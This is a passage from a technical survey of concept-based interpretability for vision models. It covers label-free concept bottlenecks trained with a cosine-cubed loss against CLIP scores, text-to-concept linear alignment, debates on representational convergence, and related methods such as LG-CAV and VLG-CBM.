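A function that is good at naming neurons may also be less reliable as a training objective. The neurons stay fixed in the naming test, but during training the optimiser can raise the similarity in any way the features allow, including ways that have little to do with the concept. The test therefore supports the choice of function but doesn't show that the trained outputs match their names. Human raters later judged that most of them did.

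### Dropping concepts that fit poorly

After training, a fifth filter removes every concept whose cosine-cubed similarity on the validation images is below 0.45, along with its row of W_c. Oikarinen and colleagues chose this cutoff by hand because they considered it a good indicator that an output is interpretable.

On CIFAR-10, the filter reduced the 147 remaining concepts to 142 by removing "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a crew", "a house" and "a wheel". Most of these are absent from or incidental to photographs of animals and vehicles. The removal of "a wheel" is more surprising, since cars and trucks are two of the ten classes. But "four wheels" passed the filter and became one of the two most heavily weighted concepts for "automobile".

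The filter measures only how well an output agrees with CLIP. A low similarity could mean either that the backbone's features lack the concept or that CLIP's scores for it are mostly noise on these images.

Switching the filter off barely changed class accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.33% without the filter and 86.26% with it. On ImageNet, the filter removed 82 of 4,462 concepts, and accuracy went from 71.88% to 71.89%. This was expected because the filters are meant to make models easier to interpret. Their effect is easier to see in the final layer's weights. In a CIFAR-10 model trained without any of the filters, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", and "a bed" had a small positive weight.

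### Backbones, concept counts and accuracy

Oikarinen and colleagues built models for five datasets. CUB is the Caltech collection of bird photographs, and Places365 contains scenes such as mountains and ice cream parlours.

| Dataset | Classes | Backbone | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder | 128 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder | 824 |
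| CUB | 200 | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 211 |
| Places365 | 365 | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 2,202 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 4,505 |

CUB has few concepts for its number of classes because its list came only from the prompt about important features. (The 142 concepts in the CIFAR-10 example come from a separate run, since each new list from GPT-3 is a little different.)

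For the two CIFAR datasets, the backbone was a CLIP encoder, chosen to match an earlier method. Mapping CLIP features to CLIP scores should be easier than mapping features from an unrelated model, so the results on the other three datasets are better evidence that the method works for backbones in general.

With the bottleneck and a final layer limited to 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.4%, compared with 88.8% for the same backbone with an ordinary final layer and no bottleneck. The corresponding accuracies were 65.1% and 70.1% on CIFAR-100, 74.3% and 76.7% on CUB, 43.7% and 48.6% on Places365, and 72.0% and 76.1% on ImageNet.

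### Later models that use the loss

The original projection layer produces one value per concept for the whole image, so a high output for "wheels" doesn't show where the wheels are. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) scores concepts at each location instead. It makes 49 copies of the image, each with a red circle at a different position in a 7 × 7 grid, and uses CLIP to score every copy against every concept. The circle focuses CLIP on that part of the image. The backbone's features also form a grid, and the projection layer applies the same weights at every position, so it has no more weights than the original. The loss is the sum of the cosine-cubed similarities over all concepts and positions.

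With the same ResNet-50 and an equally sparse final layer, accuracy on ImageNet rose to 75.3%. The extra computation is in CLIP, which has to process about 63 million marked images for ImageNet instead of 1.28 million. To test the maps, Benou and Riklin Raviv trained a version whose concepts were the ImageNet classes and compared its maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The maps classified 76.9% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 73.0% for the best of six standard heatmap methods. This is good evidence that the outputs respond in the right place to whole objects, but the test didn't cover parts and properties, such as "a red head", which make up much of a normal concept list.

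The method is harder to apply to medical images because it depends on how well CLIP represents the subject. Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested it on four medical datasets in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*. On HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, the label-free bottleneck reached 93.6% accuracy, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary classifier. They also found that slight noise in an image could change which concepts ranked highest. To address this, they deliberately added noise and then removed it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before the concept layer computed its scores.

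To recover the lost accuracy, Hu and colleagues gave the final layer the backbone's features as well as the concept scores, but this removes the bottleneck. The concept scores are weighted sums of the same features, so a linear final layer with access to both can compute exactly what it could compute from the features alone. It could reach full accuracy while giving the concepts no weight, and the concept scores then wouldn't explain its decisions.

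The loss also works without a classification task. In *CEIR*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the same projection layer on concepts from GPT-4, compressed the concept scores with a second network, and used the compressed scores to cluster images without labels. With CLIP encoders as backbones, they reported the best results to date on three standard benchmarks. Unlike Oikarinen and colleagues, they chose to keep concepts similar to the class names, but found that removing those concepts lowered performance only slightly.

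In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) used the cosine-cubed loss to add missing concepts to sparse autoencoders. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 units on a CLIP encoder's activations for ImageNet and found that it lacked 27% to 45% of the concepts in two ImageNet-related lists. They then discarded the least useful units and trained new ones for the missing concepts. They computed the loss on batches of 4,096 images, about four per ImageNet class, so a batch may contain only a few strong examples of a narrow concept.

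The new units averaged 0.32 on CLIP-Dissect's similarity score, and the autoencoder's surviving units averaged 0.24. This comparison favours the new units, because they were trained to match one CLIP model and the score is computed with another. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether the units influence a model's behaviour. They set one unit at a time to a high value and checked whether a language model connected to the encoder then named the unit's concept. The new units scored 0.23, slightly below the surviving units' 0.26, but the surviving units had been selected partly for their scores on this test. The original autoencoder averaged 0.20.

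The target scores can also come from sources other than CLIP. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained label-free bottlenecks on computer-generated pictures of objects, such as a red striped square, for which the true concepts are known. The outputs were right about the concepts 56% of the time with scores from CLIP, only 58% with scores from DINOv3, a newer vision model, and 98% when the targets were the true labels with 25% random noise.

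The projection layer can therefore learn these concepts. Random errors in its targets do little harm, because a weighted sum of features can't predict errors unrelated to the image, but the layer also learns any errors that follow a pattern in the images. Coloured shapes on a white background are an unusual test for models trained mostly on photographs, so the 56% is probably not typical of CLIP's scores.

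The original method is still a standard baseline. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* both ran its published code, the latter again with a CLIP encoder as the backbone, and *AnyBottle* also compares against it. Its accuracy is no longer competitive. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), bottlenecks built on DINOv2 reached 80.3% on ImageNet and 84.4% on CUB. Those models have a stronger backbone and are trained on yes-or-no concept labels, with the concept layer and final layer trained together, so the improvement is little evidence of how well the cosine-cubed loss itself works.

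## Aligning a whole feature space to CLIP

Text-to-concept, the linear alignment method of Moayeri and colleagues, learns to predict CLIP's whole image vector, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts as a projection layer is.

### Fitting the map

Moayeri and colleagues ran ImageNet's training images through the backbone and through the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16, and stored both outputs. With ResNet-50 as the backbone, each image supplies a pair: 2,048 features f(x) and a CLIP vector c(x) of 512 numbers. The aligner predicts the CLIP vector as Wᵀf(x) + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of 512 constants. Training looks for the values that make the average squared error as small as possible:

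W, b = argmin (1/N) Σ ‖Wᵀf(x) + b − c(x)‖², summed over the N training images

The squared length of an error vector is the sum of its squared entries, so the problem separates into 512 ordinary linear regressions, one for each number in the CLIP vector, all with the same 2,048 predictors. The formula contains no class labels, captions or concepts.

Some backbones produce features with so little variance that limited numerical precision makes the fit poor. Moayeri and colleagues found it crucial to first rescale each model's features to a variance of 4.5. About six passes over the images are then enough to fit the map. They kept the map linear because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the features.

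### Scoring a phrase

To score images for "red food", one puts the phrase into several templates, such as "a bad photo of the {label}", runs each sentence through CLIP's text encoder and averages the resulting vectors. For settings such as "in a tree", Moayeri and colleagues also inserted each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names and averaged over those, so that the vector wouldn't favour any particular object. The score is the cosine between this concept vector, t, and the aligned features. Its numerator can be rearranged:

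(Wᵀf(x) + b) · t = f(x) · (Wt) + b · t

Wt is a list of 2,048 weights, one per feature, so it serves as a row in a projection layer. The cosine also divides by the length of the aligned vector, but that length is the same for every phrase, so it doesn't affect which phrase fits an image best. The aligner has about a million weights, and computing the row for a new phrase takes one matrix multiplication and no further training. Encoding thousands of short phrases takes seconds.

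The results often look sensible. The American lobster is among the ImageNet classes that score highest for "red food", and the lowest-scoring pictures within that class show uncooked lobsters, which aren't red. Because the phrases are open-ended, the scores can also describe a whole dataset. ObjectNet, which contains photographs taken in people's homes, scores clearly higher than ImageNet for "indoors". For image searches, Moayeri and colleagues scored each part of a query separately and set a threshold for each, since CLIP's text encoder often fails to capture words like "not".

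CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of their shared space, which complicates comparing them. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of map for two older classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG19. To correct for this separation, they centred the image vectors and the concept vectors on their means before comparing them.

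### How well the map works

On ImageNet's test images, R² was above 0.6 for many pairs of models, and it was higher when the two had the same architecture or the same kind of training. Moayeri and colleagues also measured *retained accuracy*. They mapped one model's features into a second model's space, applied the second model's classification layer, and divided the resulting accuracy by the second model's normal accuracy. If a model normally gets 76% of images right and gets 57% right with mapped features, the retained accuracy is 75%.

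They compared more than two dozen models, including convolutional networks and transformers, some trained with labels and some without. Retained accuracy was generally high, including for maps into CLIP, even though CLIP was trained on captions and different images. For transformers trained with labels, it averaged more than 100%, because their features separate the ImageNet classes so well that other models' classification layers worked better with the mapped features than with their own models' features. Retained accuracy therefore depends on both the source model's quality and the map's fit, so R² is the better measure of how faithfully the map reproduces the target features.

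Maps from CLIP to other models retained less accuracy than maps to CLIP. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this mainly to CLIP's shorter vectors. A linear map from 512 numbers can span at most 512 of ResNet-50's 2,048 dimensions. The same limit affects small vision transformers, which have fewer features than CLIP's vector has dimensions and are harder to align to CLIP than ResNets are.

The direction of the map matters for another reason. Moayeri and colleagues also tried mapping CLIP's text vectors into the backbone's space and found it less effective, possibly because of the dimensions again. A later result suggests another explanation. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) used only images to fit maps between pairs of models that each have an image encoder and a text encoder. Unrestricted linear maps matched the images more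 closely than rotations did, but worked poorly on text. Text-to-concept avoids this problem because it maps only image features.

A random fifth of ImageNet's training images, roughly 256,000, was enough to fit a mapping that recovered the target's accuracy, and so were the images from about a third of the classes. The target in those trials was a self-supervised ResNet-50, not CLIP. But in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) also used a fifth of ImageNet to fit the aligners to CLIP ViT-B/16 in their tool for explaining individual predictions.

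### Classifying images by name

If the phrase scores are good, they should classify images without labelled examples, as CLIP does. Moayeri and colleagues tested this with backbones trained only on ImageNet, a dataset about 0.3% the size of CLIP's. One task was to sort ImageNet animals into 17 broad groups, such as salamanders, turtles and lizards. Self-supervised vision transformers, which were trained without class labels of any kind, reached 85%, compared with about 6% for guessing.

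The backbones also did well on images unlike ImageNet's, such as tiny or black-and-white pictures of familiar objects. In a few cases they beat CLIP, although CLIP's text encoder supplied the class vectors.

Most models were only slightly better than chance at reading handwritten digits and house numbers, and CLIP struggled too. The exception was a ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes to its input, which was about twice as accurate as the other backbones on handwritten digits but still far less accurate than CLIP.

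Most backbones named colours more accurately than CLIP did, but the test has only 11 images. Each is a uniform patch of one colour, so a single patch changes accuracy by about nine percentage points. How much the digit and colour results reveal about the backbones also depends on how much the map contributes to those results.

These scores come from an aligner trained without class labels. Training it directly to classify ImageNet images improved results on similar tasks but worsened them on unrelated ones.

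### A bottleneck without concept labels

RIVAL10 is a set of ImageNet images in ten classes, such as trucks, ships and deer, with human labels for 28 attributes. Moayeri and colleagues used it to build a concept bottleneck on ResNet-50. They used the aligner to score every image for each of the 28 attribute names, then trained a final layer to predict the class from those scores. They didn't use the human attribute labels in training, so they could check the scores against them.

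The bottleneck classified 93.8% of images correctly, close to the 94.5% reached by a linear classifier given the true attribute labels. But the scores are computed from the features of ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's class labels, and this weakens the result as evidence for the scores.

The attribute labels give a more direct check. The average AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for neuron labels, was 0.8, and 72% of the attributes scored at least 0.75. Object parts scored highest, some almost perfectly, and colours scored lowest.

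That is surprising after the colour patches, but the tasks are different. A patch has one colour, while a photograph has many, and the score covers the whole image. One of the bottleneck's mistakes illustrates the difficulty. To explain a prediction, Moayeri and colleagues computed each concept's share of the class score:

shareᵢ = wᵢcᵢ / Σ |wⱼcⱼ|, summed over all concepts j

Here cᵢ is the concept's score and wᵢ is its weight for the class. For a truck that the model classified as a ship, the concept whose share differed most between the two classes was "blue". The truck was under a blue sky, and pictures of ships usually contain a lot of blue.

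The aligner can also map vectors that don't come from images, such as the weights of the backbone's classification layer. This layer has one weight vector per class, the same length as the feature vector. Moayeri and colleagues rescaled these weight vectors, mapped them to CLIP's space and used the results to guide GPT-2, a language model, to produce one word per class. On average across three backbones, human raters judged 94% of the words relevant to pictures of the class and 67% accurate as a description of the main object. About 11% of the words named something else common in the pictures, such as "freeway" for the class "water tower".

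### Why two models might be linearly related

It isn't obvious that a linear map should work between models that learned different tasks from different images. For two classifiers with the same task, a short argument explains it. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its class scores, and each score is the product of the features and the class's weight vector. Suppose classifiers A and B give the same probabilities for every image. Leaving out constants, it follows for every class k that

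(wₖ − w₁) · f_A(x) = (vₖ − v₁) · f_B(x)

where w stands for A's weight vectors and v for B's. Stacking the equations for all classes gives M_A f_A(x) = M_B f_B(x). If M_A has an inverse, then

f_A(x) = M_A⁻¹ M_B f_B(x)

and a linear map turns B's features into A's. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proved this for a broad family of models, on the condition that the classes are diverse enough. In this case that means at least as many independent differences between weight vectors as there are features. ImageNet's 1,000 classes provide at most 999, so for ResNet-50 the argument settles less than half of the 2,048 dimensions.

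The theorem also assumes perfect optimisation on unlimited data, as Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. They extended the theory to earlier layers, where two training runs of a model should agree approximately, up to a rotation, reflection or shift. But this still applies to repeated runs of the same model on the same data, and an ImageNet backbone and CLIP differ in both training data and objective.

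Gupta and colleagues relaxed the requirement of identical data for models like CLIP. The ideal CLIP-style score for an image and a text is, up to a constant,

log [ p(image, text) / (p(image) p(text)) ]

which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Two training sets may select from the internet in different ways. If each selects images without regard to their captions, and captions without regard to their images, the ideal scores still differ only by a constant. Texts then take the place of the classes in the earlier argument. Because these models scale all their vectors to length 1, the linear map must also preserve lengths, provided the images are varied enough, which makes it a rotation or a reflection.

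The experiments fit this account. For three pairs of independently trained models, a single rotation raised the cosine between their centred vectors for the same pet photograph from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. The same rotation also aligned their text vectors. Images from 10 to 15 classes were enough to find the rotation.

A backbone trained without text has no image-text scores, so this theorem doesn't cover it either. No existing proof predicts that ResNet-50's features map linearly onto CLIP's, so the case for it is empirical. Some of the evidence is stronger than a good regression fit. Moayeri and colleagues reduced each model's features to their 40 main directions of variation, ordered by size, and fitted maps between them. Among CLIP models, and among ResNets, the largest directions in one model corresponded roughly one to one with those in another, in nearly the same order. Transformers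 trained with labels did not show this pattern.

### Are models converging?

A more ambitious explanation is that capable models are all approaching the same representation of the world. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main evidence was that better language models match vision models more closely in which items they represent as similar. The usual measure, *mutual nearest neighbours*, is the fraction of an image's ten nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its ten nearest in the other. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the vision model images and the language model their captions.

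Four studies from 2026 disagree about what this evidence shows. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity measures rise with model size even when there is no real similarity. Wider models score higher by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest score. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the image-caption pairs and recomputing the scores. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA, a measure of overall similarity, and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall layout.

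*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the result depends on whether one compares relations or distances. The researchers linked all the items in each model into a tree of the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models share. This score also rose with model ability after the correction, even though the tree spans the whole dataset. When they required the lengths of the links to match too, the trend flattened.

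Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the evidence from neighbours. They also found that the correction by Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend because it works on the best of many layer pairs. When they compared fixed layers, the trend in CKA kept its direction. They consider it still an open question whether the overall layout converges.

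Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt even the agreement about neighbours. The original test used 1,024 image-caption pairs, so an image's nearest neighbour might be only vaguely similar to it. With 15 million pairs, the score for DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The two models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Recent models haven't closed the gap, since *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared 14 DINOv2 and DINOv3 models with 23 language models on just 161 class names, and the score was 0.215.

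Text-to-concept depends much less on this dispute than it might seem, because its map connects two vision models. Koepke and colleagues also scored pairs of models of the same kind, including DINOv2 with CLIP's image encoder, and with the same millions of images those scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. CLIP's training already ties its image vectors to text, so the aligner doesn't have to learn that connection.

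These measures also do not directly test for a linear map. A linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes distances and can change neighbours. Two models could therefore be linearly related even if they disagree on neighbours, and agreement on most neighbours does not guarantee a linear relationship.

A good fit between two models' features doesn't prove that the models learned similar things, as Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They studied *stitching*, a long-used way to compare models that joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained map. People tend to conclude that the two networks learned similar things if the combined network works. But Smith, Mannering and Marcu successfully stitched together models with very different biases, and even stitched clustered random noise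 into image classifiers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that the usual procedure is at fault because it doesn't account for which changes to an image each model is insensitive to.

Text-to-concept is stricter than most stitching. It uses what *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) calls direct matching, which fits the map to the target's vectors themselves, whereas task loss matching only optimizes the combined network's performance. But clusters can help a direct match too. With 2,048 features, a linear map with a constant can normally send 1,000 class averages to any 1,000 points. So if both models group images by class, the map can get high retained accuracy, and part of its R², just by matching each group to its counterpart. A map fitted on a third of the classes also worked for the other classes, which is evidence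 that it does more than match groups. Measuring R² within single classes would be a cleaner test.

### Newer backbones

The backbones in the original experiments were trained on ImageNet, while DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images, more than 100 times as many. Training a self-supervised model on more data seems to make its features more like those of language models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that DINOv2's features matched language models' features better than did those of DINO, which was trained on ImageNet. But for a transformer trained with labels, the version trained on the larger dataset matched them less well.

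The main way to connect these backbones to text no longer uses CLIP. A method called dino.txt, which *dinov3.seg* (2026) describes and builds on, keeps the vision backbone frozen and trains a text encoder to match its features, whereas text-to-concept maps the features to existing text vectors. With dino.txt, *DINOv3* (2025) reports 82.3% accuracy on ImageNet without labelled examples, compared with 76.2% for the best of the original CLIP models. CLIP's mistakes can't carry over to the resulting scores, but errors in the text encoder's training captions can. The training also takes far more compute than a linear regression and needs captioned images.

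Other methods keep both encoders frozen and train a larger connection between them. *TDDN* (2026) connects DINOv3 to RoBERTa, a language model, with attention layers that have about 80 million trainable weights, roughly 80 times as many as the aligner for ResNet-50. A connection that large can do much of the computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the backbone's features already contained the concepts in a simple form.

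It may also be possible to align a backbone without any images. Moayeri and colleagues suggested looking for a map under which the text vectors of the class names reproduce the backbone's classification layer, and expected it to preserve the original model's behaviour more faithfully. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) applies a related idea to classifiers trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger and noisier version of ImageNet. It fits the alignment to language using the class weight vectors in place of images, either alone or together with real image-text pairs. Self-supervised backbones like DINOv3 have no class weights, so they would first need a classification layer trained on labelled images.

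## How the matching objectives differ

Label-free bottlenecks and text-to-concept differ mainly in their loss. Label-free bottlenecks fit scores, while text-to-concept fits whole vectors, but both would produce the same scores if they used ordinary least squares on the same images.

### Two routes to the same weights

The following derivation doesn't come from the papers on either method, but it needs only the standard formula for least squares. Let X be a table of backbone features, with one row per image and an extra column of ones for the constant. Let Y be the table of CLIP's image vectors for the same images. The weights with the smallest squared error are

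Ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

To score a phrase with text vector t, one multiplies the predicted image vectors by t, so the weights for that phrase are Ŵt. Brackets in a matrix product can go anywhere, which gives

Ŵt = [(XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY]t = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(Yt)

Yt contains the dot products of CLIP's image vectors with t. If all of CLIP's vectors have length 1, Yt is the phrase's column of the score matrix P, and the right-hand side is the formula for predicting that column directly from the features.

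A small example with invented numbers shows that the two routes give the same weight. Three images have a single feature with the values 1, 2 and 2, and their CLIP vectors are (1, 2), (1, 5) and (3, 3). Without a constant term, least squares gives the feature a weight of 1 for the first CLIP number and 2 for the second. For a phrase with t = (3, 1), the combined weight is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The other route first computes the phrase's scores, which are 5, 8 and 12, and fits them directly. The best weight is then (1 × 5 + 2 × 8 + 2 × 12) / (1 + 4 + 4) = 45/9 = 5.

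With least squares, a long concept list adds no information. Each CLIP vector has 512 numbers, so every column of P is a weighted sum of the same 512 columns. Fitting all 4,505 ImageNet concepts would yield at most 512 independent outputs, and text-to-concept gets all of them from one fit.

A good average fit to the CLIP vector doesn't guarantee a good fit for every phrase. "Stripes" is one direction among many in CLIP's space, and if the backbone's features contain little information about stripes, R² for the "stripes" score will be low with either objective.

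### What breaks the equality

Text-to-concept divides each aligned vector by its length before comparing it with a phrase. Two recent explanation tools, one by Yamauchi and colleagues and one in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), use the same aligner and also compare by cosine. Least-squares predictions are shorter than their targets on average because they leave out whatever the features can't predict, and the shortfall varies from image to image. Dividing by the length can therefore change which of two images scores higher for "stripes". CLIP's image vectors also need to be scaled to length 1 before the fit, or Yt will contain dot products instead of cosines.

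The cube in the label-free loss makes a bigger difference. Without it, the loss would be a correlation, and the equality would still hold. Of all the weighted sums of the features, the least-squares prediction has the highest correlation with its target, so maximising correlation gives the same weights up to scale. Oikarinen and colleagues standardise the outputs before the final layer, which removes the difference in scale. With the cube, the best weights no longer depend linearly on the column of P, so one can't compute them by combining 512 regressions.

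The training images matter too, because the factor (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ depends on them. Moayeri and colleagues fit their aligner once, on ImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues train each projection layer on the final task's dataset, so the bird classifier's layer is trained only on photographs of birds. Because that layer only has to tell birds apart, it can use a feature as a sign of "a red head" even if the feature also responds to fire engines. The ImageNet aligner has to predict CLIP's vectors for fire engines as well.

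The equality still holds with a penalty on large weights, which Moayeri and colleagues also use, as long as the penalty is the same for every output. It doesn't extend to maps in the opposite direction, such as the second map that Canizales and colleagues fit from CLIP's space to the backbone's. That map minimises errors in predicting the backbone's features, and applying it to t generally gives a different direction from Ŵt.

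### Squared error and the cube

Squared error counts a mistake of a given size equally on every image. In the earlier example with ten images, the cube strongly favoured output A, which matched CLIP on the zebra and the tiger, over output B, which matched it on the images with the lowest scores. Both outputs have a squared error of 68 in the units of the table's "Centred" column.

This matters most for rare concepts. If one photograph in a hundred shows stripes, squared error depends largely on how well the map reproduces the small score differences among the other 99. Some of those differences are noise, which is a reason to use the cube. But the low end of CLIP's scores also contains information, since CLIP-Dissect could name a heron neuron from pictures of dolphins. The cube gives that information very little weight when the scores are skewed towards a few strong matches.

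Squared error also preserves the level and scale of CLIP's scores, so a predicted score of 0.31 for "stripes" can be compared directly with CLIP's 0.31. Outputs trained with the cosine-cubed loss can't be compared this way.

### Training the aligner on class names

Moayeri and colleagues also tried training the aligner as a classifier. They encoded the ImageNet class names with CLIP's text encoder and kept the resulting vectors fixed. For each image, they computed the cosine similarity between the aligned features and every class vector, then adjusted W and b to lower the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. This version doesn't use CLIP's image encoder, and it requires images with class labels.

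For two ResNet-50s and two vision transformers, the table shows how many percentage points more accurate the squared-error aligner was than the other aligner at classifying images by name.

| Tasks | All four backbones | ResNets | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to ImageNet | −5.0 | −1.5 | −8.5 |
| Unrelated to ImageNet | +11.2 | +14.7 | +7.7 |

The related tasks include broad groupings of ImageNet classes and small pictures of familiar objects. The unrelated ones are hair colour, textures, plain colours, shapes and house numbers. One of these five datasets, the colour patches, is tiny, so the 11-point average is rough.

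Cross-entropy is low whenever an image's aligned vector is much closer to the vector for its own class name than to those for the other classes. A tabby cat photographed indoors and one photographed in a tree have the same target, so cross-entropy does not reward preserving the difference between them, which a user would need to score "in a tree" later. Squared error does reward preserving it, because CLIP's vectors for the two photographs differ.

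Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the transformers gained more from cross-entropy because their feature vectors are shorter. Shorter vectors limit how well a regression can match CLIP's vectors, but classification only requires separating the classes into clusters, which takes fewer dimensions.

A later experiment on CLIP's own features shows a similar trade-off. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues project CLIP's vectors onto a set of concept directions. One loss keeps each direction close to the text vector of its concept, and another, weighted by a constant λ, keeps the resulting class predictions close to CLIP's.

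On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, raising λ from 1 to 100 increased the harmonic mean of accuracy on classes seen and unseen in training from 68.2% to 69.2%. CLIP itself scored 69.3%. For a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue songbird, the top concept at λ = 1 was "a vibrant blue color". At λ = 100 it was "a whiptail lizard", and "a radiator cap" was also near the top. This is only one photograph, but it shows how a concept's direction can help with classification while matching the concept's name less closely.

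### Copying CLIP's scores into a concept direction

An older way to find a concept in a backbone is to train a linear classifier on labelled examples. For "stripes", the classifier separates the features of images with stripes from those of images without, and its weight vector serves as the direction for the concept. This direction is called a *concept activation vector* (CAV), and its quality drops when there are few examples.

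Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, use CLIP to make up for missing examples. They choose 1,000 probe images for each concept, half from those with the highest CLIP scores and half from those with the lowest. They then train a direction v so that its cosine with the backbone's features matches the CLIP concept score:

L(v) = average of [cos(v, f(x)) − cos(t, c(x))]² over the probe images

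Here f(x) is the feature vector, c(x) is CLIP's image vector and t is the phrase's text vector. Training changes only v. Choosing images from both ends of CLIP's score range worked better than choosing them at random. This selection has some of the same effect as the cube, since both concentrate training on extreme scores.

On its own, this loss did worse than training on labelled examples. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the two models, whose cosines have different averages and spreads. An ordinary regression would correct for the mismatch with its constant and freely scaled weights. A cosine allows neither, so the direction partly fits CLIP's average cosine instead of the differences between images.

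They made three corrections:

- **Gaussian alignment** standardises CLIP's scores, then gives them the mean and spread of the backbone's own cosines, which it estimates from pairs of probe images.
- **Concept ensemble** averages the text vectors of several templates, as text-to-concept does.
- **Deviation sample reweighting** gives more weight to probe images whose similarity to the labelled positive examples is consistent from one example to the next.

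The main test covered 468 concepts from Broden, with ten positive and ten negative examples of each. All versions of LG-CAV also used these examples in an additional classification loss. Concept accuracy is the share of held-out images that a concept's direction correctly classifies as having the concept or not, so guessing scores 50%. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between a concept's direction and the weights of related classes, multiplied by 100. These are the results for ResNet-50.

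| Method | Concept accuracy (%) | Similarity to related classes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 71.3 | 7.2 |
| Text-to-concept | 72.4 | 8.7 |
| LG-CAV without corrections | 67.5 | 6.0 |
| With Gaussian alignment | 74.2 | 16.9 |
| With concept ensemble as well | 75.6 | 20.5 |
| With all three corrections | 76.5 | 26.1 |

The full method raised concept accuracy over labelled examples by 5.1 points on ResNet-50, 8.5 on ResNet-18 and 3.3 on VGG-13. Gaussian alignment, which corrects for level and scale, contributed most to accuracy, adding an average of 5.8 points across nine backbones.

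These gains from CLIP were measured with only ten positive examples and would probably shrink with more. The comparison with text-to-concept may also be unfair, because Huang and colleagues describe that method as mapping CLIP's features into the backbone's space, the direction that Moayeri and colleagues tried and found less effective. Huang and colleagues treat the rise in the last column as a sign of quality, but a direction for "stripes" would also score higher if it had drifted towards the weights for "zebra".

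The method can also run without labelled examples if the classification loss and the reweighting are left out. To test this, Huang and colleagues wrote descriptions of 40 ImageNet classes, such as "A dog animal with thick skull and long muzzle". For each description, they took the 50 test images that CLIP ranked highest and counted how many were among the 100 that the trained direction ranked highest. On ResNet-50, the average was 77%, compared with 5% for random directions, so the trained directions reproduce much of the top of CLIP's ranking. But each description fits essentially one class, so a direction that detected only the class would probably do well too.

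On ResNet-18, copying from the largest CLIP model, ViT-L/14, gave a concept accuracy of 77.5%, while copying from the smaller ViT-B/32 gave 78.2%. Huang and colleagues suggest that ViT-B/32 responds more to the image as a whole because it divides images into larger patches, and that concepts that describe the whole image transfer more easily.

### Yes-or-no labels from an object detector

A model trained with any objective based on CLIP's image scores also learns the errors in those scores. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) gets its targets from Grounding DINO instead of CLIP. Grounding DINO is an object detector that takes an image and a list of phrases and returns a box and a confidence value for each match.

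As in the label-free method, a language model first lists concepts for each class. Srivastava and colleagues then run the detector on every training image with the concepts listed for that image's class, and discard boxes with a confidence of 0.15 or less. They label a concept 1 if it still has a box in the image and 0 otherwise, and drop concepts that have no box in any image. Dropping these is meant to remove concepts that nobody could see in a picture, such as "loud music", which appeared among the label-free bottleneck's concepts.

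The projection layer learns these labels with *binary cross-entropy*. For an output g and a label o, the loss is

−[o log σ(g) + (1 − o) log(1 − σ(g))], where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

The function σ turns the output into a probability. An output of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. This gives a loss of 0.13 if the label is 1 and 2.13 if it is 0. Because most concepts are absent from most images, Srivastava and colleagues also rescale the loss to balance the two kinds of error.

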